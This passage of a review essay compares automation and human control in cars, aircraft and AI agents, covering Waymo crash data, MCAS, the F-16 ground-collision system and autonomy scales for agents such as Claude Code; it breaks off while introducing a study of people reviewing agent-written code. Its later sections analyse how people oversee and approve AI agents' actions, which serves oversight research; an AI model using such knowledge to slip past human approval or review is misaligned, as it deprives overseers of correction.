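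Some newer evidence is more favourable. MITRE, a US research organisation, combined police reports with manufacturers' records and found significantly fewer injury crashes of the relevant kind in cars with lane centering, one of the two parts of a Level 2 system. Newer systems may be better than those Cicchino studied. Lane centering itself would be easier to credit if the benefit disappeared on slow roads, where it is mostly off. CollisionWeek's *GM-UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026) reports on a study of more than 700,000 crashes involving General Motors cars, in which driver assistance features reduced injury crashes by 14% to 57%, depending on the feature. That is encouraging for driver assistance in general, but it doesn't settle whether a car that steers continuously is safer than one that steps in only when the driver makes a mistake.

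Some evidence suggests that inattention does matter. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* reports that distracted driving contributed to 28.7% of reported crashes involving cars with low-level automation, compared with 9.8% for other vehicles. But journalists may look harder for distraction when a crash involves an automated car, and the figures don't show how often such cars crash.

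Cars with Level 2 automation have not had a clearly higher crash rate, despite the warnings about their drivers, but the promised safety benefit has not clearly appeared either. The automation may roughly make up for the attention that drivers withdraw.

### Driverless taxis compared with human drivers

The evidence on driverless cars is much stronger, but nearly all of it concerns one company, Waymo, which runs Level 4 taxis and publishes how many miles they drive without a human driver. Its competitors publish little or nothing, and US rules don't require them to.

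*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), written for IIHS, is the most recent independent comparison. It compares about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with about 222 billion miles that people drove in the same urban areas and years. It leaves out motorways, where Waymo did not run driverless cars at the time.

The main difficulty was deciding which crashes to count. Companies had to report even trivial incidents, such as a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park, while people report only about half of their crashes to the police. The three researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of the 736 crashes across all companies, 22% passed or might have passed this test. Driverless Waymo cars accounted for 64 of them.

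| Crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |
| Someone suffers a nonfatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32) |
| Only one vehicle involved | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.15 (0.06 to 0.40) |
| Side-on or at an angle | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26 to 0.59) |
| Runs into the vehicle ahead | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37) |
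| Another vehicle hits it from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) |
| Involves a cyclist | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |

A ratio of 1 means that Waymo and human drivers crash equally often. Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes. The cyclist figure is based on three crashes, so its interval runs from far fewer crashes than human drivers have to nearly four times as many.

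Waymo's own figures run to June 2026 and cover 271.3 million driverless miles, more than five times as many. The company reports nine crashes that injured cyclists, compared with about 65 expected from human drivers over the same distance. Overall, it reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. Its methods come from peer-reviewed papers. The latest, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covered 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash, and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

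The size of the benefit depends heavily on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo assumes that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues calculate 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy districts where its taxis mostly drive. Both adjustments are reasonable, but together with other differences in method they produce a benchmark five times as high. Waymo's own rate in the city, 0.67, is still 47% below the lower benchmark, and that comparison is biased against Waymo because its count includes minor injuries that people might never have reported. Only a very large error would turn Waymo's advantage into a disadvantage.

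Another possible objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, since the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that also compared its cars with only those vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries than these newer vehicles, nearly the same as its advantage over all vehicles. Drunk and distracted drivers are harder to exclude from the comparison, because nobody records how many miles people drive while drunk or distracted. Teoh and colleagues point out that being safer than the average driver doesn't by itself make a car safe.

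*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crashes instead of the crash rate, so it can include companies that don't publish their mileage. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. The pattern holds without Waymo, the dominant operator, but with much more uncertainty. Because this method doesn't measure how often each company's cars crash, the safety record of Waymo's competitors is still largely unknown.

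Jang also examined the effect of empty cars. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes in the comparison, against 66% of those with human drivers. The figure was 44% for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. They can't explain why Waymo's cars crash less often. Running empty is also partly a real benefit, because a car with a driver in reserve always has at least one person in it who could get hurt.

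### Too few miles to compare deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes among driverless cars from 2021 to 2024, but this is weak evidence that they are safer than human drivers. In the same places and years, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles. At that rate, they would average 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles, and a fleet exactly as deadly would have none about a third of the time.

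At the human rate, the 271.3 million miles that Waymo had driven by June 2026 would bring about six deaths. If Waymo had halved that rate, it would have had about three. But a fleet no safer than human drivers would have three or fewer about 15% of the time by luck, so even a real halving could go undetected. Waymo says that it has not driven enough miles to compare deaths on their own, and combines them with serious injuries. A car with so few serious crashes probably also kills fewer people, but Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to confirm it.

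A more important gap in the evidence for the argument about removing the driver is the lack of a direct comparison between the same car with and without a person supervising it. Waymo also runs cars with staff at the wheel, and 25 of its 89 police-reportable crashes happened under supervision. But it doesn't publish the mileage of those trips, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate. The Nissans and BMWs in Cicchino's study can't fill the gap because they were older, less capable cars, studied mainly on motorways. Waymo's record shows that a car can do better than ordinary drivers with nobody in reserve, but whether a supervisor would make it better or worse still has to be inferred from research on attention.

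### Who controls a car without a driver

A driverless taxi still depends on people. When a Waymo car meets an unusual situation, it can contact a member of staff, who gives it more information about its surroundings. Waymo says this person advises the car while it keeps driving itself. In remote operation, by contrast, a person works the car's controls from a distance.

Federal crash data don't distinguish remote driving from remote assistance. In the reports for 2021 to 2024, Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, listed a remote person as the operator of its driverless cars, while Waymo listed nobody, although it uses remote assistance too. The records therefore can't be used to tell how much a person did before a given crash. Teoh and colleagues want regulators to separate the two categories and define them carefully.

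Waymo says that an independent audit found its remote assistance in line with good industry practice. Its public explanation does not give the number of staff or their response time, both of which affect how much control they have. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, suppose each car requests help once every four hours and needs two minutes of someone's time. On average, only eight or nine people would be busy, so a staff of 20 would normally be enough. But if a power cut knocked out the traffic lights and all 1,000 cars requested help at once, the last car would wait more than an hour and a half. The arrangement is safe only if a car can stop somewhere harmless and wait. Rødseth and Wennersberg apply the same test to ships, comparing the warning a machine can give with the time a person needs.

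Remote staff are therefore useful when a car is stuck or can't handle a situation, but much less so in the last second before a collision. Other people control the cars much earlier, by deciding where they may go. Waymo opened its service city by city and kept its driverless cars off motorways for years. The Nissan and BMW systems were meant for motorways, but nothing in the cars restricted them to those roads, so the decision fell to the driver, who may not have known where the system would work poorly. The people responsible for the driverless taxis had more control over where they were used than the makers of the partly automated cars had over theirs.

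Companies and regulators can also act after something goes wrong. CBT News mentions several recent Waymo recalls and federal scrutiny of particular incidents. In 2026 the NTSB opened an investigation after a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old child in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Cruise stopped all driverless operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Uber's self-driving programme also ended after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. That car had a driver in reserve, and Uber responded by installing equipment to detect inattentive drivers.

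The power to halt a fleet is blunt and is usually used too late to protect the first victim. It matters more for driverless cars than for ordinary ones because a software fault may be present in every car at once, whereas other drivers don't automatically share one driver's mistake. Shared software also makes the power more effective, since one correction can reach the whole fleet.

A passenger in a driverless taxi has much less authority than the driver at Williston had, but people elsewhere can keep the taxi off a road it can't handle, change how it drives or withdraw it from service. So humans can still control a car that has no driver, and keeping a driver in reserve doesn't guarantee that control. But removing the driver moves control from the person in the car to a company and its regulators, who can only correct problems they know about. For every driverless operator except Waymo,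 regulators can count reported crashes but have no public mileage to compare them with.

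## How people and machines can check each other's errors

A person on the spot might catch a machine's error before it does harm, and the machine might catch the person's. The main safety argument for keeping automation and human control together is that two imperfect checks should catch more errors than one. This argument depends on the person and the machine failing for different reasons.

### When a second check helps

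Suppose a machine misses 1 hazard in 1,000 and a person misses 1 in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, the person also misses 1 in 100 of the hazards that get past the machine, so the share that both miss is

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

The person is ten times worse than the machine, yet the pair is 100 times safer than the machine alone.

But a person who relies on the machine may stop looking. If they miss half of the hazards that the machine misses, the share of hazards that both miss rises to 1/1,000 × 1/2, or 1 in 2,000. That is 50 times the earlier share, and half of what the machine would miss by itself. An employer might not notice for years, because the machine still catches nearly everything.

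*Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (Inagaki, 2005) describes an experiment that shows how quickly people can come to rely on a machine's warnings. Twenty students used a cruise control that kept its distance from the car ahead but couldn't brake hard. In the first three trials, they had to judge for themselves when to take over. In the next seven, an alert told them whenever the car ahead braked too sharply for the system. In the eleventh, the alert failed to sound, and the students responded significantly late.

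A person and a machine can also miss the same hazard when neither relies on the other, as when thick fog hides a pedestrian from both the driver and a camera. Suppose both miss 1 hazard in 5,000 for this reason. The machine misses another 4 in 5,000 for other reasons, and the person catches 99% of those. Together they miss about 1 in 4,800. If engineers cut the machine's other misses by 90%, the two would still miss about 1 in 5,000. Reducing the rate further would require a check that fog doesn't affect, such as radar.

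A second check can also add false alarms. Suppose the person and the machine each see a hazard that isn't there in 1 of every 1,000 safe situations, again independently. If either can apply the brakes, the car stops needlessly in about 2 of every 1,000 safe situations. If both have to agree, needless stops fall to one in a million, but the car misses about 11 of every 1,000 real hazards, because a miss by either one prevents braking. A designer therefore has to know whether a needless action is worse than a missed one.

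### Machines that overrule people

An interlock is the simplest way for a machine to limit a person. It blocks an action until a condition is met. Examples include the lockout on a patient-controlled pain pump and the device that stops pilots from engaging reverse thrust in the air.

An interlock can block a correct action if the condition it checks is badly chosen. In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus landed at Warsaw in bad weather, with its right wheels touching the runway first. The pilots knew they were on the ground, but the aircraft's software blocked reverse thrust until both main landing gear legs were carrying weight, which took about nine more seconds. The plane ran off the end of the runway, and two people died. The landing was also too fast, so the interlock wasn't the only cause.

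Automatic emergency braking goes further by acting instead of just blocking. It typically waits until a collision is less than about a second away, according to *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022). By then the driver can do little, and few drivers would rely on such a late intervention for ordinary driving. Cicchino found in 2017 that cars with both a collision warning and automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead about half as often as similar cars without them. This is a much clearer benefit than anyone has shown for partial automation that drives continuously.

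The US Air Force uses a more drastic system on its F-16 fighters. A pilot who blacks out in a tight turn, or loses track of which way is up, can fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, says on its *Auto GCAS* page that such crashes account for 26% of F-16 losses and 75% of pilot deaths. DefenceTalk reports 34 such crashes between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths.

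The Air Force tried warnings first. Amy Burns, who managed the research programme, told Air Force Magazine that the F-16 had received six warning systems and that its accident rate per flight hour had not changed. Unconscious pilots can't respond to warnings, and others ignored or switched off many of them because they found them too early and annoying.

The automatic system, in service since 2014, continuously calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it pulled up now and compares that path with a digital terrain map. If the path is about to touch the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot.

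Most of the design work on the Air Force's ground collision avoidance system went into making it wait before intervening. Test pilots flew at the ground and pulled out when they no longer felt comfortable, usually about 1.5 seconds before it would have been too late. The system acts with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left, so it rarely interrupts a pilot who knows what they are doing. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the system's three design rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid a collision. Avoiding a collision comes last because a pilot who finds the system intrusive can turn it off, and then it prevents nothing. The 15 test pilots interviewed for the study gave the lack of false alarms as their main reason for trusting the system.

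Engineers also had to decide whether the pilot or the autopilot would have final control during the manoeuvre. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, reports that pilots insisted on final authority, so the first test version let them override the autopilot at any time. In tests, a pilot who resisted it for just 0.3 seconds could lose hundreds of feet of altitude. The engineers then prevented pilots from rolling or turning the aircraft during a recovery. Pilots can still pull up harder than the computer, and can cancel the recovery with a switch on the control stick or a firm push.

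Lockheed credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the company's head in Israel said "at least" 13 pilots when announcing in December 2026 that Israel's F-16s would also get the system. A manufacturer's count is weaker evidence than a fall in the crash rate, and this one may be out of date, because Lockheed has published the same figures alongside plans for 2020. But with less than a second left, few of those pilots could have saved themselves. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98% of these deaths.

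The same idea works much less well in light aircraft. Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, tested a version for small planes such as the Cessna 172. It prevented 98.5% of collisions in more than 60,000 simulated situations. They then ran it on recordings of 8,241 real flight segments, lasting 3,377 hours. It would have taken over at least once in 34% of the segments, and 6,757 times in all, an average of twice per flight hour. Most of the unnecessary activations they examined were near runways, where a plane close to the ground is usually landing, even though the researchers had set the system to ignore the runways themselves. In one month's data, switching that rule off raised the share of flights with an activation from 34% to 60%.

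These rates are rough, since the researchers estimated each plane's attitude from position data and had no record of the wind. But even a far lower rate would be a problem, because ground collisions are rare. If one flight in 100,000 were heading for a crash, a system with these rates would take the controls needlessly on about 34,000 flights for each crash it prevented. A needless pull-up during a landing is dangerous, and most pilots would soon switch such a system off.

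### When pilots had to overrule MCAS

Boeing's MCAS is a well-known case of an automated system that people needed to stop and couldn't. Boeing added it to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's larger engines changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. When a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

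On 29 October 2018, one of these sensors on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain used a switch on the control column to bring it back up, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times. The captain then handed the controls to the first officer, whose corrections were smaller, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. Less than five months later, MCAS acted on another false reading on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died.

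Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee listed nine contributing factors in its 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash. Several were failures of engineering or maintenance. One faulty sensor was enough to trigger MCAS, which could then activate repeatedly. A repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor. A mistake during development meant that the alert for disagreement between the two sensors, which should have warned the crew, did not work on that aircraft.

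Other failures limited the pilots' ability to correct the machine. The manuals and training didn't mention MCAS, so the crew had to work out what was wrong while MCAS was pushing the nose down. The crew of the previous flight had experienced the same fault and landed safely after cutting off power to the motor that moved the tail, but they did not record this in the aircraft's log. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about three seconds. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

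The Ethiopian crew knew more, because Boeing had issued instructions after the first crash. They cut the power to the motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail by hand with the backup wheel. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS in their final report of 2022. The NTSB in the United States agreed that MCAS had played a part, but objected that the investigators had written too little about the crew, who had left the engines at takeoff power. The Ethiopians suspected that an electrical fault had caused the sensor to fail, while the NTSB suspected a collision with a bird.

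In both crashes the pilots had the authority to switch MCAS off, so giving them more authority wouldn't have helped. Boeing had in effect relied on the pilots to catch errors from a single sensor. But the bad reading that triggered MCAS also made the control column shake and set off false warnings about speed and altitude. The same fault made the machine fail and made the pilots much less likely to catch the failure. An estimate of the chance of both happening would have been far too low if it had treated them as independent.

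Boeing's redesign of MCAS, which the FAA approved in November 2020, compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree. This rule that both checks must agree makes sense here because pushing the nose down needlessly was far more dangerous than failing to push it down when needed. MCAS can also now act only once each time the angle gets too steep, and never so strongly that pilots can't counter it by pulling back on the column.

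### Feeling the machine through the steering wheel

Emergency systems take over all at once. A car can also correct its driver gently and continuously, and de Winter and colleagues disagree about whether it should. Their article grew out of ten years of classroom debates at Delft University of Technology, in which Abbink argued for shared control and de Winter for traded control. De Winter begins with six pitfalls of automation, which researchers have studied mostly where people and machines take turns:

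1. People lose track of what is happening around them, or of which mode the machine is in.
2. Their manual skills fade.
3. Their workload swings between boredom and sudden overload.
4. They take more risks, as ships did when they sailed faster after getting radar.
5. They rely on the machine when they shouldn't.
6. They distrust the machine, or find it irritating, and stop using it when it would help.

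There is less evidence that skills fade without practice than people often assume. In a 1958 experiment, people who had gone one or two years without practising a tracking task did worse for about 15 minutes and then recovered. That is reassuring for someone who plans to drive home manually, but it doesn't help a driver who has only three seconds to take over.

Abbink thinks these problems arise because the driver and the car take turns at control, and that a driver who is legally responsible for the car should share control with it instead. In the version he favours, a motor gently turns the steering wheel towards the path the computer would choose. The driver feels this as a torque, or twisting force, and can follow it or resist it without switching the system off. Because the steering wheel stays connected to the road wheels, the driver can always feel what the car is doing. If the computer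 stops steering, the driver immediately feels the force disappear.

Abbink's best evidence is a simulator study in which the automation failed without warning just before a bend. Every driver who had been letting the car steer itself went off the road, while those who had been sharing the steering with the automation stayed in their lane.

De Winter replies that this failure was about as unlucky as one could imagine, and that a fair comparison must include the crashes that automation prevents. The ordinary benefits of sharing control look small. On a narrow simulated road, drivers strayed on average 8.7 centimetres from the middle of the lane when steering alone and 7.4 centimetres with a guiding force. They also drove faster with the guidance, at 113 km/h instead of 106, which may cancel some of the safety gain. And if the driver tries to change lanes while the computer is steering to stay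 in the current one, they push the wheel in opposite directions.

His most striking argument concerns emergencies. In another simulator study, a pedestrian appeared in the car's path. The researchers compared automation that steered by itself, with the driver's wheel disconnected, against strong and weak guiding forces. They also tested automation that steered into oncoming traffic. De Winter assumes that the automation is right in 99% of emergencies and does the worst possible thing in the other 1%, and calculates the collisions to expect:

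| Who steers in the emergency | Collisions per 1,000 emergencies |
| --- | --- |
| The automation alone | 10 |
| Driver and automation, strong guiding force | 55 |
| Driver and automation, weak guiding force | 228 |

Drivers who held the wheel often stopped a correct manoeuvre from working. The calculation supports automatic steering in real emergencies, but it favours the automation in two ways. The researchers had programmed the automation to avoid the pedestrian every time, so its ten collisions come entirely from de Winter's assumed 1%. The calculation also starts from 1,000 real emergencies, so it leaves out the times a car might swerve for a pedestrian who isn't there. The Cessna results suggest that these false alarms could far outnumber real emergencies.

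Petermeijer, the third author, thinks that each side has been selective with its evidence. Nobody has shown that drivers who share the wheel for months stay mentally alert, and they might stop paying attention even with their hands on the wheel. On a test track, Petermeijer and colleagues used the same software to guide a car uncomfortably close to a parked one. Drivers with traded control took over, which turned the system off. Those with shared control could correct the car and keep the system on, though they had to push against it. Drivers preferred shared control.

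Petermeijer proposes traded control for simple settings such as motorways, where a car can give plenty of warning, and shared control where failures are harder to predict. He expects that even shared control would have to switch off in busy city centres. This was only a hypothesis, and driverless taxis have since done better in city traffic than it suggests. Their performance supports de Winter's optimism about the technology, but it doesn't refute Abbink, whose proposal was for cars in which the driver is still responsible.

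### Who should win a disagreement

Traditionally in aviation, the human must always have the final say. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft were on a collision course over southern Germany. As Inagaki recounts, both carried a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. One crew descended as instructed. The other was told to climb but followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, and the aircraft collided. The system could only advise the crews, and if it had been able to fly the manoeuvre itself, the aircraft would probably have missed each other.

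The opposite arrangement lets the machine override the person in a narrow emergency. *A theoretical framework for designing human-centered automotive automation systems* (Muslim and Itoh, 2018) describes two ways to stop a driver from changing lanes into another car. "Soft" protection makes the steering wheel harder to turn, but the driver can push through it. "Hard" protection briefly overrides the driver's steering. Hard protection was better at preventing collisions, but drivers were more willing to accept soft protection. A carmaker might reasonably choose soft protection if drivers would switch hard protection off.

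Inagaki's answer is that authority should depend on how much time is left. He works this out for an aircraft that gets an engine-failure alert while speeding down the runway. Below a certain speed, called V1, the pilot should brake. Above it there isn't enough runway left to stop, so the pilot should take off and deal with the engine in the air. The alert may be false, and the pilot may misjudge it or hesitate. Inagaki calculated the expected loss, meaning the average cost of wrong or late decisions, for a pilot and for an automatic system:

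| When the alert comes | Who should decide |
| --- | --- |
| Far below V1 | The pilot |
| Below V1 but close to it | Depends on the circumstances |
| Almost at V1, when only the computer can still brake in time | Depends on the circumstances |
| Almost at V1, when neither can brake in time | The computer |

Early in a takeoff, a pilot who reacts slowly still has plenty of runway, and may recognise a false alarm that the computer would act on. At the last moment, the right choice is always to continue the takeoff, and a pilot who brakes out of habit or fear will run off the end of the runway.

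Inagaki and colleagues used a flight simulator to test a display that told the pilot to go or abort at that last moment and left the pilot with full authority. The message helped people decide correctly, but some still overran the runway. None did when the computer could take over and continue the takeoff, although in theory the display should have worked just as well.

Because a computer that takes over without warning creates problems, Inagaki adds a level 6.5 to the ten-level scale, at which the computer tells the person what it is about to do, then does it at once. In computer simulations of a driver who had grown inattentive while using cruise control, an alert alone led to significantly more crashes than having the computer brake, either after an unanswered alert or at the same time as the alert.

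A shortage of time, however, isn't enough to justify giving a machine final authority. The crew had minutes to think when MCAS acted, so Inagaki's rule would have favoured the pilots. But even if they had had only seconds, it would have been wrong to let MCAS overrule them, because it relied on a single faulty sensor. Giving authority to the fighter system is easier to justify because it acts when the pilot no longer can, seldom acts needlessly, and returns control within seconds. The Cessna version acts just as late, but it would need to produce far fewer false alarms to justify the same authority.

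Designers can also let a person make the final decision and settle in advance which advice that person should follow. The crew who descended over Germany received opposite orders from a controller and a machine, and the rules at the time did not make clear enough which to follow. International rules now require pilots to follow the collision-avoidance system even when a controller says otherwise.

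## Autonomy and oversight in AI agents

The pilots over Germany had to choose between two orders, to climb or to descend, whereas a person supervising an AI agent may have to judge hundreds of proposed actions in an afternoon. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and taking actions, such as searching the web, editing files or running programs. Researchers don't agree on a more exact definition, as Lassiter and Bent point out in *Defining AI Agents* (2026). One definition they quote, from Anthropic, describes the models as "maintaining control over how they accomplish tasks". Several groups have rebuilt the single scale to describe how much control is left for the user.

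### Five roles for the user

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' agents by risk, traces this kind of scale back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels and SAE's levels for cars. It adopts the five levels that Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which rank an agent by its user's role:

1. **Operator:** the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
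2. **Collaborator:** both plan and work, and the user can edit what the agent has done or take over at any time.
3. **Consultant:** the agent leads and asks for the user's preferences. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over.
4. **Approver:** the agent involves the user only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential.
5. **Observer:** the agent makes every decision. The user can read its activity log and press an emergency off switch.

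Feng and colleagues imagine asking the same agent, at each level of autonomy, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the user breaks the job into parts and the agent suggests search queries. At level 4, the agent picks the sources and asks the user for little more than passwords, and at level 5 it delivers a finished report. The model and its tools stay the same, so Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. This is convincing because a developer can always make a capable agent ask before acting.

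However, their proposed test of autonomy blurs the distinction. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, then gradually adds user involvement until the agent passes. An agent that needs advice because it is incompetent could get the same level as one designed to ask for it.

The scale also builds in the old trade-off between machine autonomy and human control. From level 3 the user can no longer take over, and at level 5 the user can only switch the agent off. But nothing technical stops a developer from adding a takeover button to an agent that never asks for help.

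### The argument against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks agents by what the model decides inside the program. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive higher levels, the model picks a branch, then a tool, then whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. As the levels rise, the entries in a column headed "Who's in Control?" change from the human to the system.

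"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" (Mitchell et al., 2025) argues that risk to people rises as users cede control to AI agents. The paper sorts claims about agents from research, marketing, surveys and news under values such as safety and privacy, then judges how greater autonomy would affect each value. It also acknowledges benefits, such as more help for the user. The analysis is ethical and doesn't measure how often agents at each level of autonomy do harm.

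US computers once falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles, and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The incident is a good argument for independent checks on decisions that could start a war, but it is much less relevant to an agent that renames files.

Their definition of full autonomy is also hard to apply. In the text, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs code "beyond predefined constraints", but the table of levels omits that phrase. Under the table's definition, most coding agents should never have been built, since their job is to write and run code. The definition in the text might allow an agent confined to a sealed test environment.

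### Permission and reach as separate scales

*Separating Capability from Permission*, by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026), splits the scale into capability, rated from C1 to C5, and permission, rated from A1 to A5. It compares agents with employees, who may be able to do a job alone and still need approval. An agent's capability limits how much permission it can have, and the company chooses a level within that limit based on the risk, whether people can reverse the agent's actions, and who will answer for them. At A3 people supervise the work, and each action needs approval, a way to reverse it or some other safeguard. At A4 people set goals and limits in advance and don't approve individual steps.

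Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, keep Feng's roles with small changes and add a second scale for what the agent can see and affect. They call this scale agency, though "reach" is clearer. It runs from reasoning about text the user supplies, through read-only access to outside sources, to changes that are hard to undo, such as payments. They stress that whether an action can be undone depends on the action itself, not on who approved it.

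Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, shows how far the schemes differ. By default it asks before every file change and typed command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, but users can let it proceed without asking. Applying each scheme's definitions to the two settings gives these ranks:

| Scheme | Asks before each change or command | Full automatic approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
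| Ten-level scale | 5 | 7 or above |
| Feng and colleagues | 4, though the user can also redirect it, as at level 3 | No clear level: it seeks no approval, but the user can still redirect it |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Fully autonomous, by their table | Fully autonomous, by their table |
| Zheng and colleagues, capability | C4 | C4 |
| Zheng and colleagues, permission | A3 | A3 if people supervise and can undo its actions, otherwise A4 |
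| Safin and Balta, autonomy | 4 | 5 |
| Safin and Balta, reach | 4 if it can edit only a draft, 5 if it can release software | The same |

A company worried about its agent could turn the approvals back on, or it could remove the password that lets the agent change the live website. Neither step would change the agent's rank in Mitchell's table, and only restoring the approvals would change its rank on Feng's scale. Safin and Balta's scheme records both changes on separate axes. This is an advantage because removing the password protects the website even when nobody is watching.

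Safin and Balta don't claim that designers can set machine autonomy and human control independently. As an agent acts more on its own, people have fewer chances to correct it, so a careful designer limits what it can affect. This can preserve human control even at high autonomy, but the agent can do less.

Reversibility is also harder to judge than it looks. Zheng and colleagues treat a coding agent's saved changes as reversible because programmers can restore an earlier version. But *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that the agent may also open files, install software or run commands, which can have effects that never appear in the code.

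### What users of Claude Code do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use these settings. The company studied complete Claude Code sessions, including a sample of 500,000, and 998,481 separate actions by agents that its customers had built. Its staff could not read the conversations for privacy reasons, so Claude classified details such as task difficulty and the reasons for interruptions.

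People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% among people with about 10 sessions. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

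Anthropic thinks experienced users have changed how they supervise. They stop approving each step, watch the agent and step in when necessary. But the same figures could come from an agent that makes more mistakes. Suppose it goes wrong in 10% of a new user's turns and the user interrupts half of those:

| | Turns that go wrong | Share the user interrupts | Turns interrupted | Turns that go wrong unnoticed |
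| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New user | 10% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Experienced user, more alert | 10% | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Experienced user, harder tasks | 18% | 50% | 9% | 9% |

These numbers are invented, but they show that a higher interruption rate could come from either better oversight or more errors. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that experienced users may take on harder tasks. Longer turns could also explain the rise. If the chance of an interruption per minute stayed the same, turns 1.8 times as long would raise the rate from 5% to 9%. A new user who refuses a proposed command also corrects the agent without interrupting it, so some of the increase may reflect a change in how users correct the agent, rather than how often.

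The reasons people interrupted Claude don't fully support either interpretation. In 32% of cases people supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others stopped Claude because they had received enough help (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). Many interruptions were therefore not responses to errors, though Anthropic doesn't break the reasons down by users' experience.

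Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Fewer interventions can accompany better results, which is another reason not to use the number of interventions to measure oversight.

Anthropic also interprets the rise in automatic approval as steadily growing trust. But the software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described habits such as clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been different from the start than those who gave up after ten.

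The data come only from Anthropic's products, and the findings about experience come from software work, where people can run the result to check whether it works. Anthropic uses the data to argue that regulators shouldn't require approval of every action. The company may be right, but it sells the product, and its study doesn't count the errors that users missed.

### How well people catch an agent's errors

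In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each, with an agent to write the code. Some of the code was correct, some had a fault that made the supplied checks fail, and the rest had a fault that the checks missed. The instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

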